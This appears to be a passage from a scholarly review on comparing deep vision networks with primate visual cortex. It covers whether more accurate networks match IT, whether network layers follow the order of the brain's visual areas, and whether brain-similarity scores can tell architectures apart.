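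*Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* also found that a network can match IT's performance at categorising images without fully matching its activity. The study used 1,960 images in seven categories, made with the same kind of rendering. To make the comparison fair, Charles Cadieu and colleagues gave each network only as many features as there were recording sites and added noise like that of the neurons. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus's network equalled the IT sites at categorising the images, but neither it nor AlexNet nor HMO could account for all the explainable variance in the sites' responses.

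The IT sites that AlexNet predicted well were almost exactly the ones that Zeiler and Fergus's network predicted well, with a correlation of 0.96 between their scores across sites. Recorded V4 neurons predicted IT about as well overall, but the correlation between their scores and those of Zeiler and Fergus's network was only 0.48. V4's signals apparently help explain some IT responses that these networks miss.

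### From IT to recognition, and from recognition to IT

"Better networks are more like IT" can mean that an IT-like representation makes recognition possible, or that good recognition leads to an IT-like representation. The evidence for these two claims differs.

A little algebra supports the claim that an IT-like representation makes recognition possible. Suppose weighted sums of a network's units reproduce the IT responses exactly, so that *y* = *Wz*, where *W* holds the weights for all the sites. A linear readout that detects cars from IT is another weighted sum, *v*·*y*. Substituting *Wz* for *y* gives

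*v*·*Wz* = (*W*ᵀ*v*)·*z*

which is a weighted sum of the network's own units. A network that predicts IT perfectly can therefore support every linear readout that IT supports.

Real networks predict only part of the variance, and the readout may depend on the rest, so a closer match to the brain doesn't necessarily make a network better at its task. In the 2014 search, the networks selected for predicting IT did not recognise objects as well as those selected for accuracy. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, found that networks became slightly less accurate when trained on brain recordings and ImageNet together. In one vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the average correlation between predicted and recorded brain responses rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while recognition accuracy fell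 from 78.3 to 76.9 per cent. Four other networks changed in the same directions.

The converse claim, that networks that recognise objects well also match IT, has no algebraic support. Anyone who takes a network's accuracy as a sign that it works like IT relies on this claim. It is a generalisation from the networks that people have tested, and Yamins and colleagues restrict it to a "biologically appropriate model class". The ideal observer is outside that class, and it recognises objects well without matching IT. Whether today's largest networks belong to the class has to be tested.

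### The trend above 70 per cent accuracy

*Brain-Score* let researchers track the relationship as networks improved. The platform scores networks on several sets of recordings, including the IT data that Yamins and colleagues used. Across the networks in the original paper, ImageNet accuracy and IT predictivity correlated at 0.92, though the link was weaker among the most accurate networks. The paper also found some smaller networks that were more brain-like than many of the best performers on ImageNet.

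In *Architecture matters*, Storrs, Mehrer and colleagues found similar evidence in human IT. They recorded fMRI responses to 62 images in 24 people and used RSA to compare these responses with those of four networks. The 22-layer GoogLeNet matched IT most closely. ResNet-50, which is deeper and more accurate, did substantially worse. With only four networks, the difference could come from ResNet's particular design rather than a general effect of accuracy.

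In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), Drew Linsley, Thomas Serre and others reported that networks generally resembled IT less as they got better at recognising objects. They first found this decline in three sets of IT recordings on the Brain-Score website, then tested 135 networks on separate recordings from two macaques. The experimenters had mapped which parts of each image made the neurons fire by showing it at many positions, so that different parts fell within the neurons' receptive fields.

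In these recordings too, the more accurate networks tended to predict IT less well. The problem persisted with transformers, training without labels, extra training data and training against deliberately misleading images. The maps suggested a possible explanation. The IT neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and cues that go with faces, whereas the best-fitting units of highly accurate networks responded strongly to the background. Training networks to use the image regions that people consider important improved the predictions significantly.

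In the new recordings, however, each monkey saw only 14 images, and the electrodes were in patches of IT that respond most strongly to faces, which are not an ImageNet category. The researchers acknowledge that recording from these patches could bias the results, but they point out that the Brain-Score data, which come from neurons selective for objects, show the same decline.

In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) reported that in the Brain-Score data, the best networks predicted IT increasingly well up to about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, where they explained about half of the neural variance. Above that accuracy, the scores fell. Linsley and colleagues also tested hundreds of networks from a public library covering a decade of computer vision, using the recordings that map responses to parts of an image. EVA-02,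 a 2023 network that recognises ImageNet objects more accurately than people do, matched IT no better than MobileNetV3, a 2019 network.

They then found that, among the less accurate networks, accuracy and the size of the training set were associated with a better match. Among the more accurate ones, none of the properties they examined, including the type of architecture, the number of layers and the diversity of the training data, explained the differences in match.

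Part of the reported decline follows from how the researchers drew the trend. Their lines for the Brain-Score data connect only the networks with the best IT scores at each level of accuracy, so each line can only go down after the highest-scoring network. The line shows that the most accurate network is not the best match, but it doesn't show how steeply a typical network's score falls. The network at the peak has recurrent connections, and its designers presented it at a Brain-Score workshop as a way of improving neural predictivity. The peak may therefore lie near 70 per cent accuracy partly because people trying to match the brain built networks of about that accuracy. This doesn't explain the results from the public library, whose networks come mainly from ordinary computer vision.

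*Brain-Score* now compares the models researchers upload with dozens of sets of neural and behavioural data, covering language as well as vision, so a network's overall rank is a poor guide to its IT match. In the 2025 analysis, the best networks predict about half of the variance in IT. In 2014, HMO predicted 48.5 per cent of the explainable variance at the same recording sites. The figures are not strictly comparable because details of the scoring have changed, but a decade of large gains in recognition seems to have done little to improve predictions of these neurons.

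### Evidence for a continuing rise

Other researchers still find a positive relationship between accuracy and similarity to the brain. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, compared 594 vision networks with fMRI recordings from people looking at natural photographs. They used centred kernel alignment, which, like RSA, compares two systems' patterns of similarity between images without fitting weights to each neuron or voxel. Accuracy on ImageNet correlated with similarity to the brain at 0.53, so differences in accuracy accounted for about 28 per cent of the variation in similarity. The relationship held for small and large networks, but at higher accuracy, further gains brought smaller increases in similarity.

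Shen and colleagues see this as convergent evolution, in which machines and brains reach similar solutions independently. They also report that similarity to the brain rises before performance does during training, and suggest that this similarity may be a necessary step towards higher ability. The order alone cannot establish that, because some third change in the network could cause both. The correlation of 0.53 is also not specific to IT, because the comparison covered regions across the whole cortex.

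Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, took more control over the networks. They trained over 600 from scratch, varying the architecture, the number of parameters and the number of training images, and scored them on Brain-Score's data from macaques. They then fitted a curve to show how the match to the ventral pathway depends on the computation used in training:

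*S* = 0.48 − 0.55*C*^(−0.16)

Here *S* is the score and *C* is computation, in units of 10¹³ arithmetic operations. As *C* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the score approaches 0.48. Each hundredfold increase in computation multiplies that term by 100^(−0.16), or about 0.48, which closes about half of the remaining gap. The limit appears to be an average over several visual areas, so it doesn't establish a ceiling for IT, which gained more from additional computation than V1, V2 or V4 did.

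Gokce and Schrimpf also compared the networks' confusions between objects with those of primates. They predicted that this match, unlike the match to recorded neurons, would keep improving towards a perfect score of 1. A network can evidently make more primate-like mistakes while its internal activity gets hardly any closer to that of the neurons, so similar behaviour is a poor substitute for measuring the match to IT.

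Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf extended the work in 2026 to eight sets of recordings from macaques and humans. For networks trained on ImageNet, accuracy correlated with the IT score at 0.83 on the 2014 recordings and 0.82 on a newer, much larger set from two other macaques. In the newer set, the correlation between accuracy and the V1 score was 0.62. Returns again diminished. Different architectures had very different scores after training on few images, but their scores became similar as they were trained on more.

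### Why the studies disagree

A strong overall correlation is compatible with a decline at the top. Take six imaginary networks:

| Accuracy (per cent) | IT score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.45 |
| 70 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 0.48 |
| 85 | 0.46 |

The score falls steadily above 70 per cent, but the correlation across all six networks is still 0.91 because the steep rise among the weak networks outweighs the small drop among the strong ones.

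The networks of Gokce and colleagues cover such a wide range. Some had learned from only 565 images, one for each category, and could hardly recognise anything. When the researchers considered only networks with at least 40 per cent accuracy, the relationship still held, with a correlation of 0.67 for those trained on ImageNet. But this check averaged the scores over all eight sets of recordings and many brain regions. It also combined networks above and below 70 per cent accuracy, so it does not test whether the match to IT falls beyond that point.

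The two groups also got networks of varying accuracy in different ways. Gokce and colleagues' weaker networks were often standard architectures trained on too few images. Linsley and colleagues used a public library of fully trained networks, whose accuracy differs because engineers improved the designs, data and training methods. Training an undertrained network on more images may well make it more like IT, even if the engineering that raises accuracy from 75 to 90 per cent does not.

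The choice of measure probably matters more than the species or recording method. Storrs and colleagues found that a very accurate network matched human fMRI data poorly, while Gokce and colleagues found a strong positive relationship in macaque neurons, so neither result is specific to one species. When Gokce and colleagues repeated their analysis with RSA and centred kernel alignment, which don't use fitted weights, the trends were in the same direction but weaker. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) compared 80 networks on 69 neural and behavioural measures and found an average correlation between measures of only 0.198, so a network that ranks high on one measure may rank low on another.

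The scores also depend on the amount of brain data and the method used to predict the brain's responses. Gokce and colleagues found that fitting the weights on more images raised the scores more than anything else they varied, even though the network stayed the same. On the newer macaque recordings, replacing the weighted sum with a more flexible method raised the average correlation from 0.80 to 0.85. These changes are larger than many differences between leading networks.

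Standard scores may also be too coarse to separate the top-ranked networks. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) used the usual procedure to compare a wide range of vision networks with human fMRI responses to videos, and the networks looked equally brain-like. The study then applied a stricter test, based on the fact that each brain region resembles some regions more than others, in a pattern that is highly stable from person to person. A network layer that truly matches a region should reproduce that region's pattern, but even top-ranked networks often failed this test.

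The levelling-off is better supported than the decline, because both groups found it, each using a different collection of networks. Evidence for the decline comes mainly from Linsley, Serre and their collaborators, and from a range of accuracy that the other studies did not examine separately. The levelling-off alone makes accuracy an unreliable stand-in for IT match, since many current networks are well past 70 per cent. EVA-02's superhuman accuracy gives no reason to expect that knowledge of IT would help us understand EVA-02 more than it would help us understand MobileNetV3.

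## Do a network's layers follow the order of the brain's visual areas?

The layers of trained networks broadly follow the order of the brain's visual areas. Early layers tend to match early visual areas best, and late layers tend to match inferior temporal (IT) cortex best. But the order is loose, and it is weaker in many of the more accurate networks. It also disappears in a test of whether brain activity can substitute for a layer's activity.

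If a network's layers match V1, V2, V4 and IT in that order, the network may process images in the same stages as the ventral pathway. Someone trying to understand a middle layer could then start from what physiologists know about V4. A single IT score is weaker evidence, because it shows only that one part of the network resembles one part of the brain.

### The evidence for a shared order

Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte compared AlexNet with early visual cortex as well as with IT. Their RSA scores (tau-a) for the human data show two different peaks:

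| AlexNet layer | Early visual cortex | Human IT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 7 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The match to early visual cortex peaks at layer 2 and then declines, while the match to IT keeps rising until layer 7. Layer 1 hardly matches early visual cortex, even though its edge filters are the usual example of resemblance to V1. Recordings from macaque V1 also count against pairing V1 with the first layer. *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* found that the fifth of 16 convolutional layers in VGG-19, a deeper network, predicted V1 responses best. That layer explained 51.6 per cent of the explainable variance, against 31 per cent for the first.

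V4 falls between the early visual areas and IT. Lindsay recounts that the last layer of the network that Yamins and colleagues built best predicted macaque IT, and the layer before it best predicted V4. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* reports the same order in another network, where the first half of the layers gave the best predictions of V4 and the second half gave the best predictions of IT.

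Güçlü and van Gerven (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations*, mapped the order across the human brain. They used fMRI recordings of one person looking at 1,870 greyscale photographs, and matched each voxel with the layer, of a network's eight, that best predicted its response. The average matched layer was 1.8 for voxels in V1, 2.3 in V2, 3.0 in V4 and 4.9 in the lateral occipital complex, which they place in the rear part of IT.

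These averages rise steadily, but they cover only the 30 per cent of voxels in those four areas that some layer predicted better than chance. For a typical voxel in V4 and the lateral occipital complex, predicted and measured responses correlated at 0.30, which corresponds to 9 per cent of the variance, with no correction for noise. Individual feature maps also followed the order. For example, one map from layer 1 predicted voxels with above-average accuracy only in early visual areas, and one from layer 5 did so only in later areas. But every map that predicted one voxel accurately also predicted others, and several maps predicted each such voxel, so maps and voxels did not correspond one to one.

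If the stages correspond, later layers should also match later brain activity. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* (Cichy, Khosla and colleagues, 2016) tested this with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of neural activity from outside the head, millisecond by millisecond. Fifteen people looked at 118 photographs. The researchers computed an RDM of the brain activity at every millisecond and found when it best matched each layer's RDM. The correlation between layer number and the time of the best match was 0.35. This positive correlation came from the last four layers, since the correlation among the first four was weak and negative.

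Other evidence on timing is mixed. Greene and Hansen (2018), in *Shared spatiotemporal category representations in biological and artificial deep neural networks*, recorded scalp EEG while people viewed scenes. Early layers best explained the first 200 milliseconds of activity at all electrodes. After that, late layers best explained activity over the right occipito-temporal region, but early layers remained the best match at most other electrodes.

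Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, found a much closer match in time, with a correlation of 0.96, for DINOv3, a large vision transformer that learns without labels. The match in space was weaker, with a correlation of 0.38 between a brain region's distance from V1 and the depth of the layer that best matched it, so distance accounted for about 14 per cent of the variance. Raugel and colleagues acknowledge that distance is a coarse measure of a region's place in the hierarchy, and their regions extended well beyond the ventral pathway, as far as the prefrontal cortex.

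### What untrained networks show

Some of the likeness exists before any training. Suppose each layer applies 3-by-3 filters, and pooling then halves the width and height of its output. A unit in the first layer depends on a patch of the image 3 pixels wide, a unit in the second on a patch 8 pixels wide, and a unit in the third on a patch 18 pixels wide. These patches, called receptive fields, grow with depth whatever the weights are, and a unit that combines many earlier units can respond to more complicated patterns. If this growth alone produced the match with the brain's areas, networks with random weights would show the same order.

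The layers of an untrained network do not follow the order of the brain's visual areas. When Cichy and colleagues tested an untrained copy of their network, every layer resembled brain activity to some extent, but deeper layers tended to match earlier activity, with a correlation of −0.6 between the two orders. The untrained copy matched V1 better than the trained network did, and matched IT worse. In DINOv3, the deepest layers also tended to predict the earliest brain responses at first, but this order reversed early in training. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* found that the best layer for V4 was usually deeper than the best layer for V1, but that in an untrained network the same layer was best for both.

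The order also depends on the kind of training. Cichy and colleagues trained one copy of their network on photographs with randomly assigned labels and another on images of pure noise, and neither showed any order in time. A copy trained to classify scenes showed about as strong an order as the one trained to classify objects. In the V4 study, V1 and V4 matched the same layer in networks trained to find edges, solve jigsaws or locate vanishing points, as they did in the untrained network.

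The order therefore comes from learning as well as from stacking layers, which makes it the kind of unengineered similarity that Lindsay asks for. But a network may not need to be very similar to the brain to show the same order. Both systems begin with patterns of light and end with a representation that separates kinds of object, so features of intermediate complexity are likely to come in between, even if the two systems compute them differently.

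### Replacing a layer's activity with brain activity

Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, proposed a test based on how the network uses a layer's activity. If a layer corresponds to V4, the network should answer "car" when that layer's activity is replaced with V4 activity recorded while a monkey looks at a car.

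The brain and the network have different numbers of elements, so the first step is to fit a linear map *W* that converts recorded activity *r* into the layer's activity for the same images. The researchers then take images that they left out of the fitting, insert *Wr* at the chosen layer, and run the rest of the network, *g*, as usual:

output = *g*(*Wr*)

The network receives no image, so any correct answer has to come from the brain recording.

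To see why this is stricter than correlation, suppose a layer has ten independent features with equal variance. Nine encode surface texture and one distinguishes animals from other things, and the next layer uses only that one. A brain area that carries the nine texture features and nothing about animals would account for 90 per cent of the layer's variance. But if the area's activity replaced the layer's, the network would do no better than chance at detecting animals. Linear predictivity and RSA measure the variance that two systems share, whether or not the network uses it.

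Sexton and Love applied the test to VGG-16 with two sets of human fMRI data and one set of macaque recordings. Activity from every area along the ventral pathway worked best when they inserted it into the later layers, including activity from V1 in the human data and V4 in the macaques. When they analysed the same macaque recordings with linear predictivity, however, they found the familiar order, in which earlier visual areas match earlier layers.

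One could object that late layers worked best only because the recordings were too poor to reproduce the fine detail in an early layer. Sexton and Love reply that data too poor to drive a layer cannot establish a correspondence with it either. When they replaced the brain data with a compressed version of each image's pixels, the earliest layers worked best, so the method does not always favour late layers. They also added noise to the network's activity and found that later layers reduced it instead of amplifying it. These checks answer much of the objection, but the pixel data contained no measurement noise, so weak signals may still explain part of the result for V1.

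Sexton and Love propose feedback within the brain as the explanation. In the macaque recordings, they tested whether past activity in V4 helped predict later activity in IT, and vice versa. The influence ran first from V4 to IT for overall firing, but first from IT to V4 for information that could drive the network to the right output. Most of V4's activity may therefore reflect the image's simpler properties, while a smaller part carries information about the object, fed back from IT.

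This would reconcile the two tests, but it would also limit how much we can learn about a middle layer from V4. VGG-16 passes signals only forwards, so its middle layers cannot contain anything computed in later layers. Some of what physiologists learn about V4 would then have no counterpart in the layer that best predicts V4.

### How strong the order is in different networks

Nonaka, Majima and colleagues (2021), in *Brain hierarchy score*, used fMRI data from three people to measure how closely the layers of 29 networks follow the order of the brain's visual areas. For each unit, they found which area best predicted its activity among V1, V2, V3, V4 and a combined region of higher visual cortex. They then calculated the rank correlation between the units' layers and the positions of their best areas. They repeated the analysis in the other direction, finding the layer that best predicted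 each voxel, and averaged the two correlations. The same calculation between different people's brains gave 0.59, a practical upper limit for a network's score.

AlexNet scored 0.42, and ResNet-152, which is far deeper and more accurate, scored 0.14. Across all 29 networks, the score correlated with ImageNet accuracy at −0.73. Yet in the same fMRI data, more accurate networks were better at predicting voxels in higher visual cortex, with a correlation of 0.68. A network can therefore become better at linearly predicting a late area while its layers follow the order of the visual areas less closely.

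The wiring explains some of this. ResNets have skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the layers that follow, so units deep in the network can still resemble early visual areas. Other networks run filters of several sizes side by side, so a single layer mixes units that match different areas. When Nonaka and colleagues added either design to AlexNet, its score fell slightly. Skip connections can be found in a network's published design without any brain data, and they are a more direct guide to what its deep layers contain than the hierarchy score is. The score also leaves out units that none of the five areas could predict well enough, which made up 43 per cent of units on average.

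Naming a network's parts after brain areas doesn't guarantee that its layers follow the order of those areas. CORnet-S, whose parts are named V1, V2, V4 and IT, scored 0.41, about the same as AlexNet. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight networks with EEG recordings layer by layer and found that the "IT" layer of CORnet-S matched the brain as poorly as the deepest layers of the other convolutional networks. The electrodes were at the back of the head, where signals from early visual areas may dominate, so this is only weak evidence against a match to IT itself.

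*Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (2024) reports that networks with a more brain-like order forget less of what they have learned when engineers fine-tune them, that is, train them further on a new task. The paper uses a trained model to find which layer of a network best predicts each voxel. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, showed a clear progression from early to late areas. The last layer of a network trained on ImageNet matched only middle-level areas, and the last layer of SAM, which outlines objects, matched low-level ones.

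If this result holds up, the order could help an engineer choose a network to fine-tune. But it wouldn't show that the order causes the robustness, because broad training might produce both. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images, hundreds of times as many as ImageNet has. And even if the order reliably predicted forgetting, we still wouldn't know which computations the network preserves.

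### Whether a layer relates to every area as its counterpart does

Matching each area to its best layer discards information about how well that layer matches all the other areas. The stricter test from *Only Brains Align with Brains* keeps this information in an alignment pattern. To get the pattern for V1, the researchers use V1 activity in one person to predict or match every visual area in another person, and list the scores. They make the same kind of list for a network layer and correlate the two. With invented scores, the comparison might look like this:

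| Compared with | V1 | V2 | V4 | IT | Correlation with the brain's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | – |
| Layer A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.999 |
| Layer B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.91 |

Both layers score 0.6 for V1, so they tie in an ordinary ranking of V1 models. But layer A, like V1 itself, matches the other areas less and less the further along the pathway they are. Layer B matches every area about equally well, which suggests its features are so varied that a weighted sum of them can fit almost anything.

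The study compared 47 networks with fMRI recordings from ten people watching three-second videos. For several areas, the brain's patterns resembled the anatomical connections between regions, as mapped in scans of 1,065 other people. No network matched these patterns as well as one person's brain matched another's. The V-JEPA 2 networks, which learn from video without labels, scored highest overall on the standard measures but matched the patterns of most areas poorly. When measured by linear predictivity, they predicted V1 and higher areas about equally well.

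The researchers therefore distinguish a tool, which predicts an area's responses, from a model, which computes in a similar way to the area. Reproducing the pattern is necessary but not sufficient for being a model in this sense, because a layer could relate to all the areas just as V1 does and still compute its features differently.

### What a layer's position reveals

Because a network like AlexNet shares the order of the brain's visual areas, its layers can be roughly described by that order. Simple properties of the image dominate the early layers, and information about the kind of object becomes prominent in the late ones. The division isn't strict, though. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* found that the orientation of lines, the classic V1 property, can also be read from activity in macaque IT, and that some units in the top layers of convolutional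 networks respond to it too. An "IT-like" layer may therefore still carry information about edges.

Researchers can also get the same description more directly by training linear classifiers on each layer to detect orientation, texture or object category, and checking at which layers each one succeeds. This requires no brain data, and it applies equally to networks whose layers do not follow the brain's order.

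Neither method shows how each stage transforms its input. Two networks could both progress from edges to shapes to objects and get the same hierarchy score, even if one recognises the pale dog by its fur and the other by the hedge behind it.

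## Does a high score single out one way of working?

A high IT score does not single out one way of working. Networks with very different designs match IT about equally well, and even language models that receive only written captions predict macaque IT fairly well. When researchers replace the brain with a network whose design they know, the standard methods sometimes identify the wrong network as the best match. Specially designed images better distinguish networks with the same score.

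This affects whether knowing about IT can help people understand a network. If two networks compute differently but match IT equally well, at least one of them computes differently from IT, and the score doesn't show which.

### Nine architectures with equivalent scores

*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) compared nine convolutional networks with fMRI recordings from 24 people viewing 62 images. The networks had 8 to 201 layers and 1.24 million to 138 million adjustable parameters. All nine had learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and the researchers also tested an untrained copy of each.

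They scored every network by RSA, before and after fitting its features to IT. To fit a layer, they found the 100 directions along which its activity varied most across 3,020 other photographs, computed an RDM for each direction, and fitted a weighted sum of these RDMs to IT's, much as Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte had done with AlexNet. They then combined the layers in the same way, and did this for the unfitted networks too. They tested the results on images and people left out of the fitting.

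The table shows how much of the explainable variance in IT's dissimilarities, after ranking, the nine networks accounted for on average:

| | Features not fitted | Features fitted to IT |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained networks | 12 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Trained networks | about 20 per cent | 48 per cent |

Training alone improved the untrained networks' figure by about 57 per cent, and fitting alone by about 73 per cent. Fitting helped the trained networks much more than the untrained ones, which suggests that training produces useful features and fitting corrects their proportions.

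Storrs and colleagues used an equivalence test to check whether the differences between networks were reliably smaller than the variation among people. Simply finding no significant difference would have been weak evidence that the networks were equally good, because a small experiment can miss a real difference. After training and fitting, all 36 pairs of networks were equivalent by this standard. Before the features were fitted, 8 pairs differed by more than the threshold. Much of the apparent difference between architectures therefore came from the proportions of their features.

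The same networks became equivalent as models of V1 when the researchers fitted them to V1 instead, with more weight on the earlier layers. V1 and IT have very different RDMs. One person's V1 RDM correlated with the average IT RDM at 0.163, while one person's IT RDM correlated with it at 0.383. Fitting can evidently make the same network a good model of either area.

All nine networks were convolutional and passed signals only forwards, so they may have scored alike because they work alike. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested more varied designs in *System Identification of Neural Systems*. They scored 15 networks on Brain-Score's macaque recordings. Four were vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image in a single layer. The 15 networks' IT scores had a standard deviation of only 0.016. In V1, however, networks designed with known properties of V1 did clearly better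 than the rest.

A larger study by Colin Conwell and others, *A large-scale examination of inductive biases* (2024), examined how a network's design and training affect its match to the brain. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) cites this study and the work of Storrs and colleagues as evidence that qualitatively different networks can be indistinguishable when researchers fit them flexibly to brain data.

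A network can reach a competitive score without being trained on a recognition task. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* describes networks trained only to reproduce fMRI responses from category-selective areas of the human brain, such as the one that responds most strongly to faces. These networks predicted responses to new images about as well as leading networks trained on other tasks.

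### Predicting IT from a caption

Conwell, McMahon and colleagues (2025), in *Monkey See, Model Knew*, tested models that never received the images. They gave sixteen language models five one-sentence captions, written by different people, for each of 1,000 photographs and averaged the resulting activity. They then fitted weights to predict how the brain responded to the photograph itself. The recordings came from four people and six macaques. Five of the macaques had electrodes in IT and one had electrodes in V1.

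| Recordings | Vision models | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Macaque IT | 0.441 | 0.338 |
| Human higher visual cortex | 0.365 | 0.332 |
| Macaque V1 | 0.341 | 0.107 |
| Human early visual cortex | 0.335 | 0.178 |

The language models scored about three-quarters as high as the vision models in macaque IT, and the gap was smaller in human higher visual cortex. Their poor scores in early visual areas show that the fitting procedure cannot get good predictions from just any rich set of numbers.

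Macaques have no language, so Conwell and colleagues propose that captions and visual cortex both reflect the structure of the visible world. For example, photographs of dogs and photographs of horses have similar captions because dogs and horses look alike and turn up in similar scenes. Other researchers had taken language models' success at predicting responses in human visual cortex as a sign that language shapes human vision.

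The language models depended on vision indirectly, since the people who wrote the captions had already recognised the objects. But a language model has no edge filters and no receptive fields that grow from layer to layer. It can share with IT only which scenes it treats as similar, not the way IT works that out from light. If a language model can score 0.338 without processing any images, a vision network's score of 0.441 is weak evidence that the network processes images as IT does.

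The result also extends the ideal-observer test by Yamins and colleagues, in which category labels alone predicted IT less well than a network did. A caption contains more than a label, because it may mention several objects, their surroundings and what they are doing. The vision models still had a clear lead in macaque IT, so captions evidently omit something that these neurons respond to.

### Why different networks can predict equally well

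Fitting gives a network many ways to score well. Conwell and colleagues used 1,000 images and compressed large layers to 5,920 numbers per image, so the prediction for one recording site could use almost six weights per image. The usual precautions against overfitting keep such a prediction from scoring well by reproducing noise, but they don't test how the network computes its features. Any network scores well if some weighted sum of its features follows the site's responses to this kind of image.

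A layer offers more usable sums if its activity varies in many independent directions. Researchers measure this with effective dimensionality. They find the layer's principal directions, which are uncorrelated with one another, and the variance *λ* of its activity along each. A standard formula is

effective dimensionality = (*λ*₁ + *λ*₂ + …)² / (*λ*₁² + *λ*₂² + …)

Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner found that networks with higher effective dimensionality tend to predict visual cortex better. Effective dimensionality measures how evenly a network's responses vary across different directions. It is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of the squared variances. If four directions have variances of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the result is 16/16, or 1. If each has a variance of 1, the result is 16/4, or 4. Part of a high score might therefore reflect a large and varied supply of features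 rather than a special likeness to the brain.

Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, showed that dimensionality is only half of the explanation. In their analysis, the error of a prediction is a sum over a layer's principal directions:

*E* = *W*₁*E*₁ + *W*₂*E*₂ + …

Here *W*ᵢ is the share of the neurons' response variance that lies along direction *i*, and *E*ᵢ is the fraction of that share that the regression fails to learn:

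*E*ᵢ = [*κ*² / (1 − *γ*)] × 1 / (*pλ*ᵢ + *κ*)²

Here *p* is the number of images used for fitting, and *κ* and *γ* are the same for every direction and depend on all the variances, *p* and the penalty. A regression learns high-variance directions from few images and needs many more to learn low-variance ones. A network therefore predicts a brain area well if the area's responses lie mostly along the network's high-variance directions. It can also predict the area well if the network's variance is spread so that the regression learns many directions.

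The same total error can consequently have different causes. Take two invented networks, each with four directions:

| | Error from each direction | Total error | Error radius | Error dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Network B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4 |

The radius is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. The dimension is the total error squared, divided by the sum of the squared errors, so the total error equals the radius times the square root of the dimension. Network A fails badly on one property of the responses and network B makes a small error on each of four, but they get the same ordinary score.

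Canatar and colleagues applied the theory to 516 layers from 32 networks. It predicted the measured errors for IT almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.97). Layers with similar errors varied in radius and dimension. They also combined the variances of one layer with the alignment values *W* of another to see which mattered more. For IT, using the alignment values of late layers reduced the error. Training also improved predictions by aligning the networks better with the brain's responses. The variances alone, and therefore effective dimensionality alone, could not explain the scores.

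How much dimensionality matters also depends on the measure. When Storrs and colleagues kept only the 100 strongest directions in each layer, the correlation between the trained networks and human IT rose by about 25 per cent, even before they fitted the features. In the one network they examined closely, extra directions stopped helping after about 50. They used RSA, in which irrelevant features can lower the score, whereas a regression can mostly ignore them.

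### Can the method find a network that researchers already know?

Nobody knows which network, if any, computes as IT does, so researchers cannot tell from a comparison with the brain whether the method picked the right one. Model recovery avoids this problem by using a known network in place of the brain. Researchers include the same network among the candidates and check whether it gets the best score.

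Han and colleagues did this with six networks: three ordinary convolutional ones, the recurrent CORnet-S, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which combines image patches without convolution or attention. They recorded 3,000 units from each target layer, using the same 3,200 images of rendered objects that Brain-Score uses for IT. For all but the Mixer, the matching candidate was a separately trained copy that started from different random weights. The conditions were much easier than in a real experiment, because the activity contained no noise and far more units were recorded. The researchers estimate that brain recordings cover the equivalent of at most 200 units per layer.

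Linear predictivity was highest for the correct architecture for most target layers, but for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, another architecture had a higher median score. A researcher who trusted the method would have mistaken ResNet18 for CORnet-S and wrongly concluded that it has recurrent connections. Han and colleagues point out that neuroscientists have argued for recurrence in the ventral pathway partly on the basis of such scores. This criticism does not affect the separate evidence from the timing of IT responses.

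Centred kernel alignment, which fits no weights, always ranked the correct architecture first, although others sometimes scored nearly as high. The correct architecture's lead grew when the researchers included every unit in the target layer. Natural photographs also separated the candidates better than the textures and noise patterns that Brain-Score uses for V1 and V2.

In a harder test, Han and colleagues left the target's architecture out of the candidates and tried only to identify whether the target was convolutional or a transformer. Neuroscientists are in a similar position, since none of their candidates is a copy of the brain. The test compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets. The two groups' scores overlapped heavily at almost every layer. With linear predictivity, the groups did not differ significantly for three layers of VGG13, six of ResNet34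 and one of the transformer ViT-L/16. The answer could therefore depend on which examples of each type a researcher happened to test.

Han and colleagues also found that AlexNet predicted the macaque recordings as well as, or slightly better than, it predicted another AlexNet's units. This suggests that even the right architecture might get only a middling score, which makes such a score poor evidence against an architecture. The result doesn't mean that AlexNet is more like a macaque than like another AlexNet, because the recordings and the units differ in many ways.

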